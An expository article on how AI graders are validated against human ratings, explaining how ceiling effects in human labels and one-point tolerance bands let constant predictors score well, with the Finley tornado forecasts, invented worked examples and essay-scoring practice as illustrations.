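# Ceiling effects and lenient tolerance bands in human-rated AI evaluation sets

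## How graders are checked against human ratings

Having people read everything an AI system produces costs too much, so companies and researchers often use a grader (or judge), a model or program that scores outputs in place of a human rater. A grader may rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, or decide whether the reply breaks a safety rule. Before relying on a grader, they need to check it, usually by comparing its scores with the scores people gave the same items. This is called meta-evaluation.

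If people rated nearly every reply 4 or 5, and a grader counts as right whenever its score is within one point of the human score, then a rule that gives every reply a 4 will be right nearly every time. High agreement on such a set therefore doesn't by itself show that a grader judges replies well. It may only reflect the narrow range of human ratings and the wide tolerance.

### From many ratings to one figure

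A human-rated evaluation set is a collection of items (replies, summaries, images, essays) together with the ratings that people gave them on a fixed scale. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one such set for figures in computer-science papers. Sixteen annotators scored 1,200 published figures from 1 to 10 on up to five qualities, including visual clarity and the match between figure and caption. The annotators trained on a pilot of 50 figures. At least three of them rated each figure, and they had to support every score with evidence from the figure, its caption or the text that cites the figure.

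People who rate the same item often disagree, so researchers usually combine their ratings into one reference score, the human label, by taking the mean, the median or the majority choice. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, describe this as common practice in software engineering. One of the sets they re-analysed holds 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in code. Six volunteers scored from 0 to 4 how well each message captured the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on 45% the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Taking the median gives every message a single label that doesn't show whether the raters agreed. He, Shan and colleagues use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating such a label as the only correct answer.

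Meta-evaluation compares the grader's score on each item with the human label and summarises their agreement in a single figure. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a judge of scientific formulas in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* In their test, language models try to work out a hidden equation from simulated experiments. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each submitted formula with the hidden one and scores it on a five-level scale, which includes 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula, 0.5 for the already published form of the law, and 1 for the complete hidden structure. Huang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with majority labels from five domain experts on 135 items. Agreement was 0.84 on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure for ordered scales that corrects for chance and penalises errors by squared distance; perfect agreement scores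 1. That figure is within the range of agreement between pairs of human raters.

Two simpler measures show how often the judge chose exactly the experts' level and how often it missed by one level. A reader cannot work out either from the 0.84 alone.

### The basic measures

A grader's exact accuracy, which some researchers call exact match, is the share of items on which it gives the same level as the human label. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments and write that people who validate judges rely heavily on this figure. They object that it does not correct for chance agreement, so it changes with the mix of labels in the set.

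Within-one accuracy is a more lenient measure, the share of items that the grader scores within one point of the human label. The tolerance band is the distance within which a score still counts as correct, here one point either way. School testing programmes that score essays by machine call this adjacent agreement. A band has a practical use when labels are averaged. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the human label was the mean of 16 expert ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, which a judge that gives whole numbers will seldom match exactly. That judge came within one point of the mean on 57.5% of the items.

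Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the grader's score and the human label, so lower is better. It measures how far off each score is rather than marking it right or wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which uses a scale much longer than five points, reports an MAE against the average human score of 27.71 for LLaMA-3-8B and 18.64 for Qwen2.5-7B. The offset, which is the grader's mean score minus the mean human label, adds the direction of the error, which MAE ignores. LLaMA-3-8B had an offset of +23.04, so nearly all of its error came from scoring higher than the humans.

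Suppose human raters score four replies 5, 5, 4 and 2, and a grader scores them 5, 4, 4 and 4. The grader matches two of the human scores exactly, so its exact accuracy is 50%. It is within one point on three, so its within-one accuracy is 75%. The gaps are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.75.

A constant predictor gives every item the same score without reading it. On the same four labels, a constant of 4 gets one exactly right, so its exact accuracy is only 25%, and its MAE is 1, higher than the grader's. But three of the four labels lie within a point of 4, so its within-one accuracy equals the grader's. The best constant depends on the labels and the measure. Deng and colleagues report such a constant as the floor a judge must beat before its score is meaningful.

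### Two meanings of "ceiling"

"Ceiling" has two meanings in this literature. One is a ceiling effect, where ratings cluster at the top of the scale and show little difference among good items. Clustering at the bottom is a floor effect. The labels in Deng and colleagues' set average 8.13 out of 10, in part because published figures are mostly good. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the experts and the judge both rated "actionability" near the maximum, which left little variation for comparing their rankings.

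The "human ceiling" is the level of agreement that human raters reach with one another, which researchers treat as the most one can reasonably ask of a grader. It is distinct from a ceiling effect, which concerns where scores fall. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model's response was an instance of a given violation. Its verdict matched a human annotator's in 86.7% of comparisons, while two annotators matched each other in 88.9%. On that evidence, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, though both figures rest on small samples, with 30 responses per annotator.

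Human ceilings can be much lower than that. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators independently labelled 168 images, and on average two of them chose the same score for 57.6% of the images. The researchers had chosen images that spanned the whole rubric, not just its easy end. The human ceiling therefore depends on the question, the number of levels on the scale and the items included.

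Agreement between human raters isn't strictly a limit on how well a grader can agree with the label. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, points out that the label in essay scoring is often the mean or sum of several raters' marks. An average has less random error than a single rater's mark, so a very good grader can agree with the average better than two raters agree with each other.

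The two ceilings are easy to confuse because a ceiling effect can raise the human ceiling, at least when agreement is measured as a plain percentage. Raters who give almost everything a 5 will agree with one another for that reason alone. But a high average does not guarantee close agreement. In Deng and colleagues' set, where the labels are near 8, two raters' scores are within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time.

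### The Finley forecasts of 1884

An early dispute over a constant predictor arose in weather forecasting, and Murphy (1996) reconstructs it in detail in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. That July he published the percentages of his forecasts that were correct, which generally exceeded 95%. Murphy pools the counts as follows:

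| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 (28 + 2,680) of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That figure is the base rate of quiet weather, meaning its share of all the occasions. A predictor that always names the same class has an accuracy equal to that class's base rate.

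Finley studied the maps, but he was right less often than a constant rule that always forecast no tornado. The two gave the same answer on 2,703 occasions and differed only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. He was right on 28 of those and the rule on 72, which accounts for the rule's entire lead of 44 correct forecasts.

Finley's forecasts did carry some information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, with the other 72% being false alarms, and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. He gave warning of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have missed them all. Percentage correct still ranked him below the constant forecast, which has no skill, because it gave correct forecasts of no tornado the same credit as correct forecasts of a tornado. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult,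 as Finley's percentages did.

Finley's critics disagreed about how to fix the score. One of Gilbert's proposals was to leave out the correct "no tornado" forecasts and divide the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 0.228. The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes Finley had caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, while always saying "no tornado" scores zero because it catches nothing and raises no alarms. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle first devised a chance-corrected index, but by 1888 he had rejected any percentage that mixes such different kinds of prediction. He drily thanked Finley for a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations", and thought that correcting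 them for chance only made the worthlessness harder to see.

The case is now standard in teaching forecast verification, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. Even so, meteorologists have had to rediscover parts of it. Murphy records that Gilbert's ratio reappeared in 1949 as the "threat score" and again in 1975 as the "critical success index".

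### Two hundred chatbot replies

Finley had two possible outcomes and no tolerance band. Graders of AI output often use longer scales, where a near miss may count as a hit. In an invented example, people label each of 200 chatbot replies with a whole number from 1 to 5. There are 110 fives, 60 fours, 16 threes, 8 twos and 6 ones, with a mean of 4.30. The set has a clear ceiling effect, with 170 of the 200 labels at 4 or 5.

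A judge then reads the same replies and scores them on the same scale. Each row of the table shows how the judge's scores are distributed for replies with a given human label.

| Human label | Judge: 5 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
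| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 55 | 73 | 47 | 17 | 8 | 200 |

Exact matches lie on the diagonal from the top left (45 replies that both sides scored 5) to the bottom right (4 replies that both scored 1). Many replies lie to the right of the diagonal, where the judge scored lower than people did. The judge is strict, giving 55 fives where people gave 110, and it gave a score of only 3 to 20 of the replies that people thought excellent.

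However, the judge's scores do depend on what the replies say. Of the 14 replies that people labelled 1 or 2, the judge gives 13 a 1 or a 2 and the last one a 3. A constant predictor that always gave a 4 would score all 200 replies the same, including the six worst and the 110 best.

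## Why human ratings pile up at one end of the scale

In the invented set of 200 replies, 85% of the labels were 4 or 5. Some widely used real sets are more lopsided. *SummEval* (2020) introduced a set of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems, which three experts and five crowd workers scored from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. According to *ReFeR* (2024), about 1,300 of the summaries (roughly 81%) have a 5 for consistency and about 1,100 (roughly 69%) have a 5 for fluency. *HypoEval* (2025) describes both distributions as "highly skewed towards 5" and suggests the skew as one reason its own grading method did worse on them.

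Coherence ratings are split more evenly than consistency ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, grouped the summaries by the experts' median coherence score and found nearly as many at 1 to 3 as at 4 or 5. The same experts rated the same summaries for consistency, so the pile-up on consistency must depend partly on the question they were asked.

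HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built for training models that score chatbot responses, shows a similar contrast. At least three annotators rated each of its 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Wang and colleagues give means and standard deviations but not the share of responses at each level. For coherence, though, those two figures narrow the share of 4s to a small range. The mean is 3.64, so the average response falls 0.36 short of the maximum. The standard deviation of 0.65 limits how many responses can fall short by more than one point. If the labels are whole numbers, between 69% and 73% of them must be 4s.

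*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) gives the same statistics for human ratings of model responses in two other sets, FLASK and BiGGen Bench.

| Set and quality | Scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Share at top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 1–5 | – | – | about 81% |
| SummEval, fluency | 1–5 | – | – | about 69% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0–4 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 69–73% (calculated) |
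| HelpSteer2, correctness | 0–4 | 2.96 | 1.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0–4 | 2.87 | 1.27 | – |
| FLASK, human ratings | 1–5 | 3.81 | 1.10 | – |
| BiGGen Bench, human ratings | 1–5 | 3.49 | 1.41 | – |

All of these means lie above the middle of the scale, but only some of the sets have a severe ceiling effect.

### Strong systems and filtered pools

The simplest cause is that the systems do well on the quality being rated. Mean coherence rose from 3.30 in the original HelpSteer set to 3.64 in the newer set. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses, and conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for such models. The comparison isn't clean, because the prompts and the annotation process also changed. Helpfulness barely rose, from 2.79 to 2.87, and its standard deviation grew from 0.98 to 1.27. The better systems were near the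 top of the scale on coherence but still had plenty of room to improve on helpfulness. SummEval may understate the problem for newer work, since its 16 systems predate current language models and make more surface errors.

Researchers also shape the distribution when they choose which items to have rated and which ratings to release. A pool of published work, like the set of figures from computer-science papers, has already passed review. Other filters remove items on which annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues dropped a prompt if annotators' helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. If the highest and lowest of three scores on a 0-to-4 scale are at least three points apart, the mean of all three must lie between 1 and 3. The contested responses therefore had average scores in the middle of the scale, and dropping them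 tends to leave a larger share at the ends.

Choosing which responses to include can also reduce a pile-up. UltraFeedback is a large set of responses scored by GPT-4 and arranged in pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Its scores are so skewed towards the maximum that Girrbach and colleagues used only the rejected responses, which still average 3.32 out of 5.

Safety sets often pile up at the harmless end instead. Most ordinary conversations contain nothing harmful, so when raters score a sample of them for harm, most get the lowest rating, much as most entries in Finley's table were "no tornado". Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, avoided this by having a model write 600 sentences at varying levels of toxicity. But they excluded the most toxic ones to protect the annotators, which left fewer sentences at the toxic end of the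 scale.

### What the top level asks for

On some scales, a text gets full marks if it has no faults. Under SummEval's definitions of consistency, fluency and relevance, raters deduct for faults such as invented facts, bad grammar or redundant content. Only coherence is defined positively, as sentences that build into a unified whole. High scores far outnumber low ones on the three criteria defined by faults, but not on coherence. This is only suggestive, because there are just four criteria and the systems may have been better at those three.

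Small differences in a rubric's wording can move the same item up or down a level. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) gives a judge a fluency rubric in which a summary earns a 5 if it has "few or no errors" and reads easily. The rubric in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reserves the 5 for flawless grammar and excellent writing. A plain, competent summary with one slip could get a 5 under the first rubric and a 4 under the second. A summary earns a 5 for consistency, even under the stricter rubric, if everything in it agrees with the source, so all accurate summaries tie at the top score.

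### Lenient raters

Raters may also give high scores because giving low ones is awkward or takes effort. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) asked evaluators to score sentences for grammar, fluency and adequacy, and invited them to rewrite any sentence they gave a 3 or less. Rewriting was optional, but evaluators could avoid the request by giving a 4. The mean scores were 4.63, 4.53 and 4.46 out of 5. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the sentences deserved those scores or the evaluators were generous.

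Leniency is easier to see when a second group rates the same outputs. On the 2,001 FLASK responses, human raters were slightly more generous than GPT-4, averaging 3.81 to its 3.62. SummEval has a larger gap, between its crowd workers and its experts. Haldar and colleagues measured the two groups' agreement on fluency at −0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. Alpha would have been close to zero if both groups had given nearly everything a 5. The experts' scores were mostly at the top, so the crowd must have scored lower. A set built from the crowd's fluency ratings would have had a weaker ceiling effect, though not necessarily better labels.

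Rating items one at a time may also encourage leniency, since a competent reply looks fine when there is nothing to compare it with. But that can't be the whole explanation, because consistency and coherence scores still piled up at the high end even though SummEval's raters saw several summaries of the same article together and HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses to each prompt in sequence.

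### Averaging and rounding

The rule for combining ratings also changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose each rater independently gives an item a 5 with probability 80% and otherwise gives it a 4. With three raters, the mean is exactly 5 on only 51% of items, because all three must choose 5. With fifteen raters, it is exactly 5 on fewer than 4%. Averaging moves the labels away from the end of the scale and clusters them around 4.8. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings show this effect. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and no sentence had a mean of 7.0, so the researchers treated 6.7 and above as the maximum.

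Taking the median, or rounding the mean to a whole number, makes the labels pile up at the top again. Under either rule, two 5s out of three are enough for a label of 5, and 90% of items in the same example get that label. Haldar and colleagues use the median of the three experts' ratings as the label for SummEval, so when two experts give a summary the top score, the third can't lower its label.

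Rounding also affects graders. In the scoring method that Haldar and colleagues used, the judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 5, and its final score is the probability-weighted average, rounded to the nearest whole number. A judge that puts 55% on 5, 30% on 4 and 15% on 3 has an average of 4.4, so its final score is 4, even though 5 was the most likely score.

### Items that are alike, and scales that are too coarse

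When ratings pile up at 5, the items may be equally good on the quality being rated, or they may differ in ways the scale has no level for. The first case calls for harder items and the second for a better scale.

Rating the items again on a finer scale is one way to check the original scale. If new distinctions appear and agree with independent evidence, the original scale was too coarse to record them. Girrbach and colleagues provide data for such a check on graders. Twelve judges scored pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had already picked the better one. They scored each response separately, first from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 10.

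| Judge and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Both judges tied less often on the longer scale. Llama 70B's correct choices rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the shorter scale had obscured distinctions that the judge could make. InternLM2.5's correct choices rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so the extra levels added noise. Fewer ties therefore don't show that a finer scale is better unless the new choices are mostly correct.

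People and graders may also ignore the extra levels of a finer scale. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) asked a judge to rate the readability of school science texts from 0 to 100. Although the texts came from twelve school grades, 81.3% of the scores fell on three values.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of unused levels by showing raters two items that both received a 5 and asking which is better. If different raters keep choosing the same item, the scale missed a real difference. If their choices split evenly, the items are probably alike. Evidence from model graders suggests that this can work, with limits. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small models pairs of passages that human assessors had placed in different relevance classes, and asked for the better one in both orders. When a model chose the same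 passage both times, it agreed with the assessors 85% to 93% of the time. But in 24% to 45% of pairs, its choice changed with the order. The assessors had rated those passages differently, so inconsistent choices don't prove that two items are equal.

The third check is to have experts re-rate the items. SummEval's experts distinguished between the four criteria, which its crowd workers scored almost interchangeably, but the experts still gave most summaries high scores for consistency. That makes it more likely that most of the summaries were consistent with their articles, at least as far as a five-point scale can show.

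### Where graders' own scores pile up

Graders also produce skewed scores, sometimes on items that clearly differ in quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had nine model-written solutions, five of them wrong, and one correct solution by an expert. The two Qwen models' scores clustered near 10, especially the larger model's, while the two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Half the solutions were wrong, so uniformly good items can't explain the clustering.

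Clustered scores can still carry information. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the larger Qwen judge scored the correct one higher 69.5% of the time and the larger GPT-OSS judge did so 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times per solution, and averaging may have recovered small differences that a single whole-number score would hide.

Model judges that score a response without a reference answer also tend to give high scores. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. As with people, the ratings depend on the question asked. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate their own attempts at tasks and found that 37.3% of confidence ratings were at the maximum of 10, but only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the favourable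 end of their scale.

Model graders' scores don't always cluster where human ratings do. On SummEval, *ReFeR* reports that smaller models often give uniformly high scores, like the human ones. But the two judges that Haldar and colleagues tested had negative agreement with the experts on fluency (−0.42 and −0.11). The experts mostly gave 5s, so the judges must have scored lower. The judging prompt may have contributed, since it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries are in lower case.

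The mismatch is reversed for search results. The four models in Yu and colleagues' study rated 45% to 67% of passages above the human label on a scale from 0 to 3, and only 5% to 12% below it. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3. More often they gave it a 1 or 2, so they gave fewer 0s than the human raters did.

### How the choice of scale changes agreement

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that twelve graduate students and six language models gave the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, which is 1 when the two match perfectly, was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100. Everyone could give fractional scores on every scale, so the number of available levels doesn't explain the differences.

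The ranking of scales varied by task. The 0 to 10 scale gave the best agreement for responses from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, while the 0 to 100 scale gave the best agreement for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 25 items, so these differences are weak evidence for choosing a particular scale.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the judges' scale and converted the results to the 1-to-7 scale their human raters used. Finer scales did slightly better, with an average error per item of 0.44 points for scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, against 0.55 for 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, who changed the scale for the human raters as well.

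For toxicity, changing the scale alone moved a judge's offset by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges treated zero as "neutral". If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean no toxicity, that score converts to a 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the effect.

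Adding levels to a rating scale does not keep improving a judge's consistency either. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimated the share of variation in a judge's measurements that reflects real differences between items rather than measurement error. For the naturalness of chatbot dialogue, that share ranged across seven judges from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale, from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, and from 0.81 to 0.95 on a seven-point scale.

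Whatever scale researchers choose, the automatic judge and the human raters need the same instructions. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that the fluency prompt in G-Eval, a widely used judging method, used a 1-to-3 scale, while SummEval's human raters had used a 1-to-5 scale with different criteria. The mismatch significantly lowered the judge's correlation with the human ratings.

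## What a tolerance band counts as correct

Within-one accuracy is one case of a more general measure, within-k accuracy, which is the share of items where the grader's score g lies no more than k points from the human label h:

A(k) = (number of items with |g − h| ≤ k) ÷ (number of items)

Setting k to 0 gives exact accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives within-one accuracy. Each item counts as either right or wrong, so with k = 1, a one-point miss gets full credit and a two-point miss gets none, the same as a four-point miss.

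If a predictor gives every item the same score c, its within-k accuracy is the share of human labels that lie between c − k and c + k. The best c is the one whose range contains the most labels. Choosing it takes only a rough idea of where the labels lie and no knowledge of any single item.

A one-point tolerance band covers much of a short scale. It includes three levels around any score that isn't at the end of the scale, so on a three-point scale the middle score always counts as correct. Two such bands cover a five-point or six-point scale, so one of them must hold at least half the labels. Always giving the best single score therefore achieves a within-one accuracy of at least 50% on these scales, however the labels are distributed. If the labels are spread evenly over five levels, always giving a 3 achieves 60%. A ten-point scale needs four bands, which lowers the guaranteed minimum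 to 25%.

### A different best constant for each measure

The table below compares several predictors on the invented set of 200 chatbot replies, where the labels run from 110 fives down to 6 ones. The judge is the strict one introduced with that set. The last row is for scores drawn at random in the same proportions as the human labels.

| Predictor | Exact accuracy | Within-one accuracy | MAE | Mean squared error |
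|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 55% | 85% | 0.70 | 1.46 |
| Always 4 | 30% | 93% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Always 4.3 | 0% | 85% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| The judge, which reads the replies | 42% | 87% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Random draws | about 40% | about 79% | 0.94 | 1.94 |

On every measure, some constant does at least as well as the judge, but it isn't always the same constant.

The constant prediction with the highest exact accuracy is the most common label, which is 5. For within-one accuracy, the best constant prediction is the middle of the three adjacent levels that hold the most labels. Here that is 4, because levels 3 to 5 hold 186 of the 200 labels.

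The constant prediction with the lowest MAE is the median of the labels. Raising a constant slightly moves it closer to the labels above it and further from those below, so the average distance keeps falling until half the labels lie on each side. More than half the labels here are fives, so the median is 5. For squared error, the best constant is the mean, 4.3, because a constant's mean squared error equals the variance of the labels (0.97 here) plus the square of the constant's distance from the mean.

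Comparing a judge with the wrong constant can therefore make the judge look better than it is. Because 5 is the most common label, someone might compare the judge's within-one accuracy of 87% with the 85% for always giving a 5, and conclude that the judge is slightly ahead. But always giving a 4 scores 93%, six points more than the judge.

The two also miss different replies. The judge is off by more than one point on 26 replies, all of which it scored too low. The constant of 4 misses only 14, but those 14 are all the replies people labelled 1 or 2.

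A one-point band also does not reward a grader for using the ends of the scale. Any label within a point of 5 is also within a point of 4, so a grader that changed all its 5s to 4s would never lower its within-one accuracy, and would raise it whenever the label was a 3. A developer who picks the grader with the highest within-one accuracy may therefore end up with one that seldom distinguishes good replies from excellent ones.

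### How much skill can add

A normal curve shows how the band and the spread of the labels interact. Suppose the labels follow such a curve with standard deviation s, and a score counts as correct if it is within d of the label. The best constant is the mean. It is correct whenever a label lies within d/s standard deviations of the mean, which happens with probability

2Φ(d/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

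Now take a judge whose scores have a correlation of r with the labels and are calibrated, meaning that the items it scores at any given value have labels that average that value. Such a judge accounts for a share r² of the variance in the labels. The remaining variance, s²(1 − r²), is the variance of its errors, so their standard deviation is s√(1 − r²). The judge is correct with probability

2Φ(d / (s√(1 − r²))) − 1

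For labels with a standard deviation of 0.7, the two formulas give these results:

| Correlation with the labels | Correct within half a point | Correct within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the constant) | 52.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.3 | 54.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.6 | 62.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.8 | 76.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.9 | 89.9% | 99.9% |

With a one-point band, a judge with a correlation of 0.6 is correct on 92.6% of items, only about eight points more than a constant. That lead matters more than it seems, because the judge misses fewer than half as many items (7.4% instead of 15.3%). But a reader who sees only the 92.6% can't tell what a constant would have scored.

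Changing the width of the band doesn't help much. These formulas depend only on the ratio of d to s, and for a correlation of 0.6 the judge's lead peaks at less than 11 points, when the band extends about 0.9 standard deviations on each side. A narrower band mainly lowers both figures, so the constant no longer looks like a good grader.

The formula for the judge also gives optimistic results because it leaves out any offset in the judge's scores. If the judge with a correlation of 0.6 scored every item half a point too low, its one-point accuracy would fall from 92.6% to 81.0%, below the constant's. This is roughly what happens in the invented set, where the judge's offset is −0.55.

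A calibrated judge's scores must also be less spread out than the labels, with a standard deviation of r times s. If the scores instead have the same mean and spread as the labels, the variance of the errors is 2s²(1 − r), which is smaller than the constant's only if r is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.6, a judge like this is within a point of the label 89.0% of the time. A grader with a moderate correlation can therefore raise its accuracy by keeping its scores close to the middle, and in the limit it gives every item the same score.

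Real marking data show the same trade-off. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three language models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual scale from 0 to 100. All three models' marks were too close to the middle, with standard deviations 0.46 to 0.83 times those of the human marks. On average, the models gave assignments below 50 nearly 12 marks too many and first-class assignments (70 and above) nearly 12 too few.

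Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three, had an MAE of 7.39 marks. Adding 3.9 marks to each of its scores to remove its offset lowered the MAE to 6.71. When Corsi and colleagues instead stretched its scores to match the human mean and spread, the MAE rose to 7.58, because stretching also enlarged the errors.

### Adjacent agreement in essay scoring

The one-point band comes from testing programmes in which two people read each essay. Powers (2000) writes in *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* that many of these programmes traditionally reported only the share of essays on which the two readers agreed exactly or within one point. He used data from about the first 1,500 people to take the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission, to show how much of this agreement could arise by chance. He recommended routinely adding a chance-corrected statistic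 such as Cohen's kappa.

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warned that short scales inflate adjacent agreement. On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, nearly all the levels are adjacent, and he wrote that agreement below 90% would be surprising. The short scale can't fully explain such high agreement, because two raters who picked levels at random, with equal chances, would be within a point of each other only 62.5% of the time. To reach 90%, they must either share some judgement or cluster their scores. Stemler also noted that adjacent agreement is almost always lower at the ends of the scale than in the middle, where a score has a neighbour on both sides.

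Adjacent agreement can vary little between questions on a working exam. The published "percent agreement" for MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing tests for teachers, is the sum of exact and adjacent agreement. On four written questions in two subjects, it ranges from 98.6% to 99.4%, while exact agreement ranges from 67.4% to 77.2% and the reliability coefficient from 0.75 to 0.86. Percent agreement is only 0.8 percentage points higher on the most reliable question than on the least reliable one.

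Raczynski (2014) dropped the tolerance band for this reason and counted only exact matches as accurate. His dissertation compared two ways to train raters. In it, 66 people scored 50 essays from a statewide writing test, and more than 99% of their scores were within a point of the experts'. Counting all of those scores as accurate could hardly have shown a difference between the two methods.

School testing has since moved towards other measures, but it still uses the band. The West Virginia Department of Education (2018) lists "exact agreement" and "exact and adjacent agreement" as separate measures, alongside QWK and the standardised difference between mean scores. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service treated agreement with human scores as only one of several kinds of evidence for a scoring system.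 They also asked whether the system suited the test's purpose and how its scores related to independent measures.

In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025) applies the 2012 standards with QWK as the main statistic. He also uses the standardised difference in means and exact agreement, which he calls less reliable because uneven score distributions can skew it. These three statistics do not include adjacent agreement.

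His data also show that a constant can do well without a ceiling effect. PERSUADE is a collection of 25,996 argumentative essays by American school students, scored from 1 to 6, and its scores form a fairly regular hump:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essays | 4.0% | 21.9% | 32.2% | 25.9% | 12.7% | 3.4% |

A grader that gave every essay a 3 would match the human score exactly on 32.2% of these essays and come within one point on 80.0%. Ormerod's trained models matched the human score exactly on 67% to 69% of the test essays, more than twice as often. On within-one accuracy, even a perfect grader could score only 20 percentage points higher than the grader that always gives a 3.

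### Other tolerance bands

Researchers now use "adjacent" for quite different tolerances. Corsi and colleagues count a mark as adjacent if it is within three marks of the human one. The three universities allow only certain marks, 17 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 32 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human marks on the test assignments had standard deviations of 7.0 to 11.2, so three marks is about a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation. Under this strict band, the individual models' adjacent agreement was only 26% to 49%. These figures are not comparable with the adjacent agreement of 90% or more that is common on a scale from 1 to 4.

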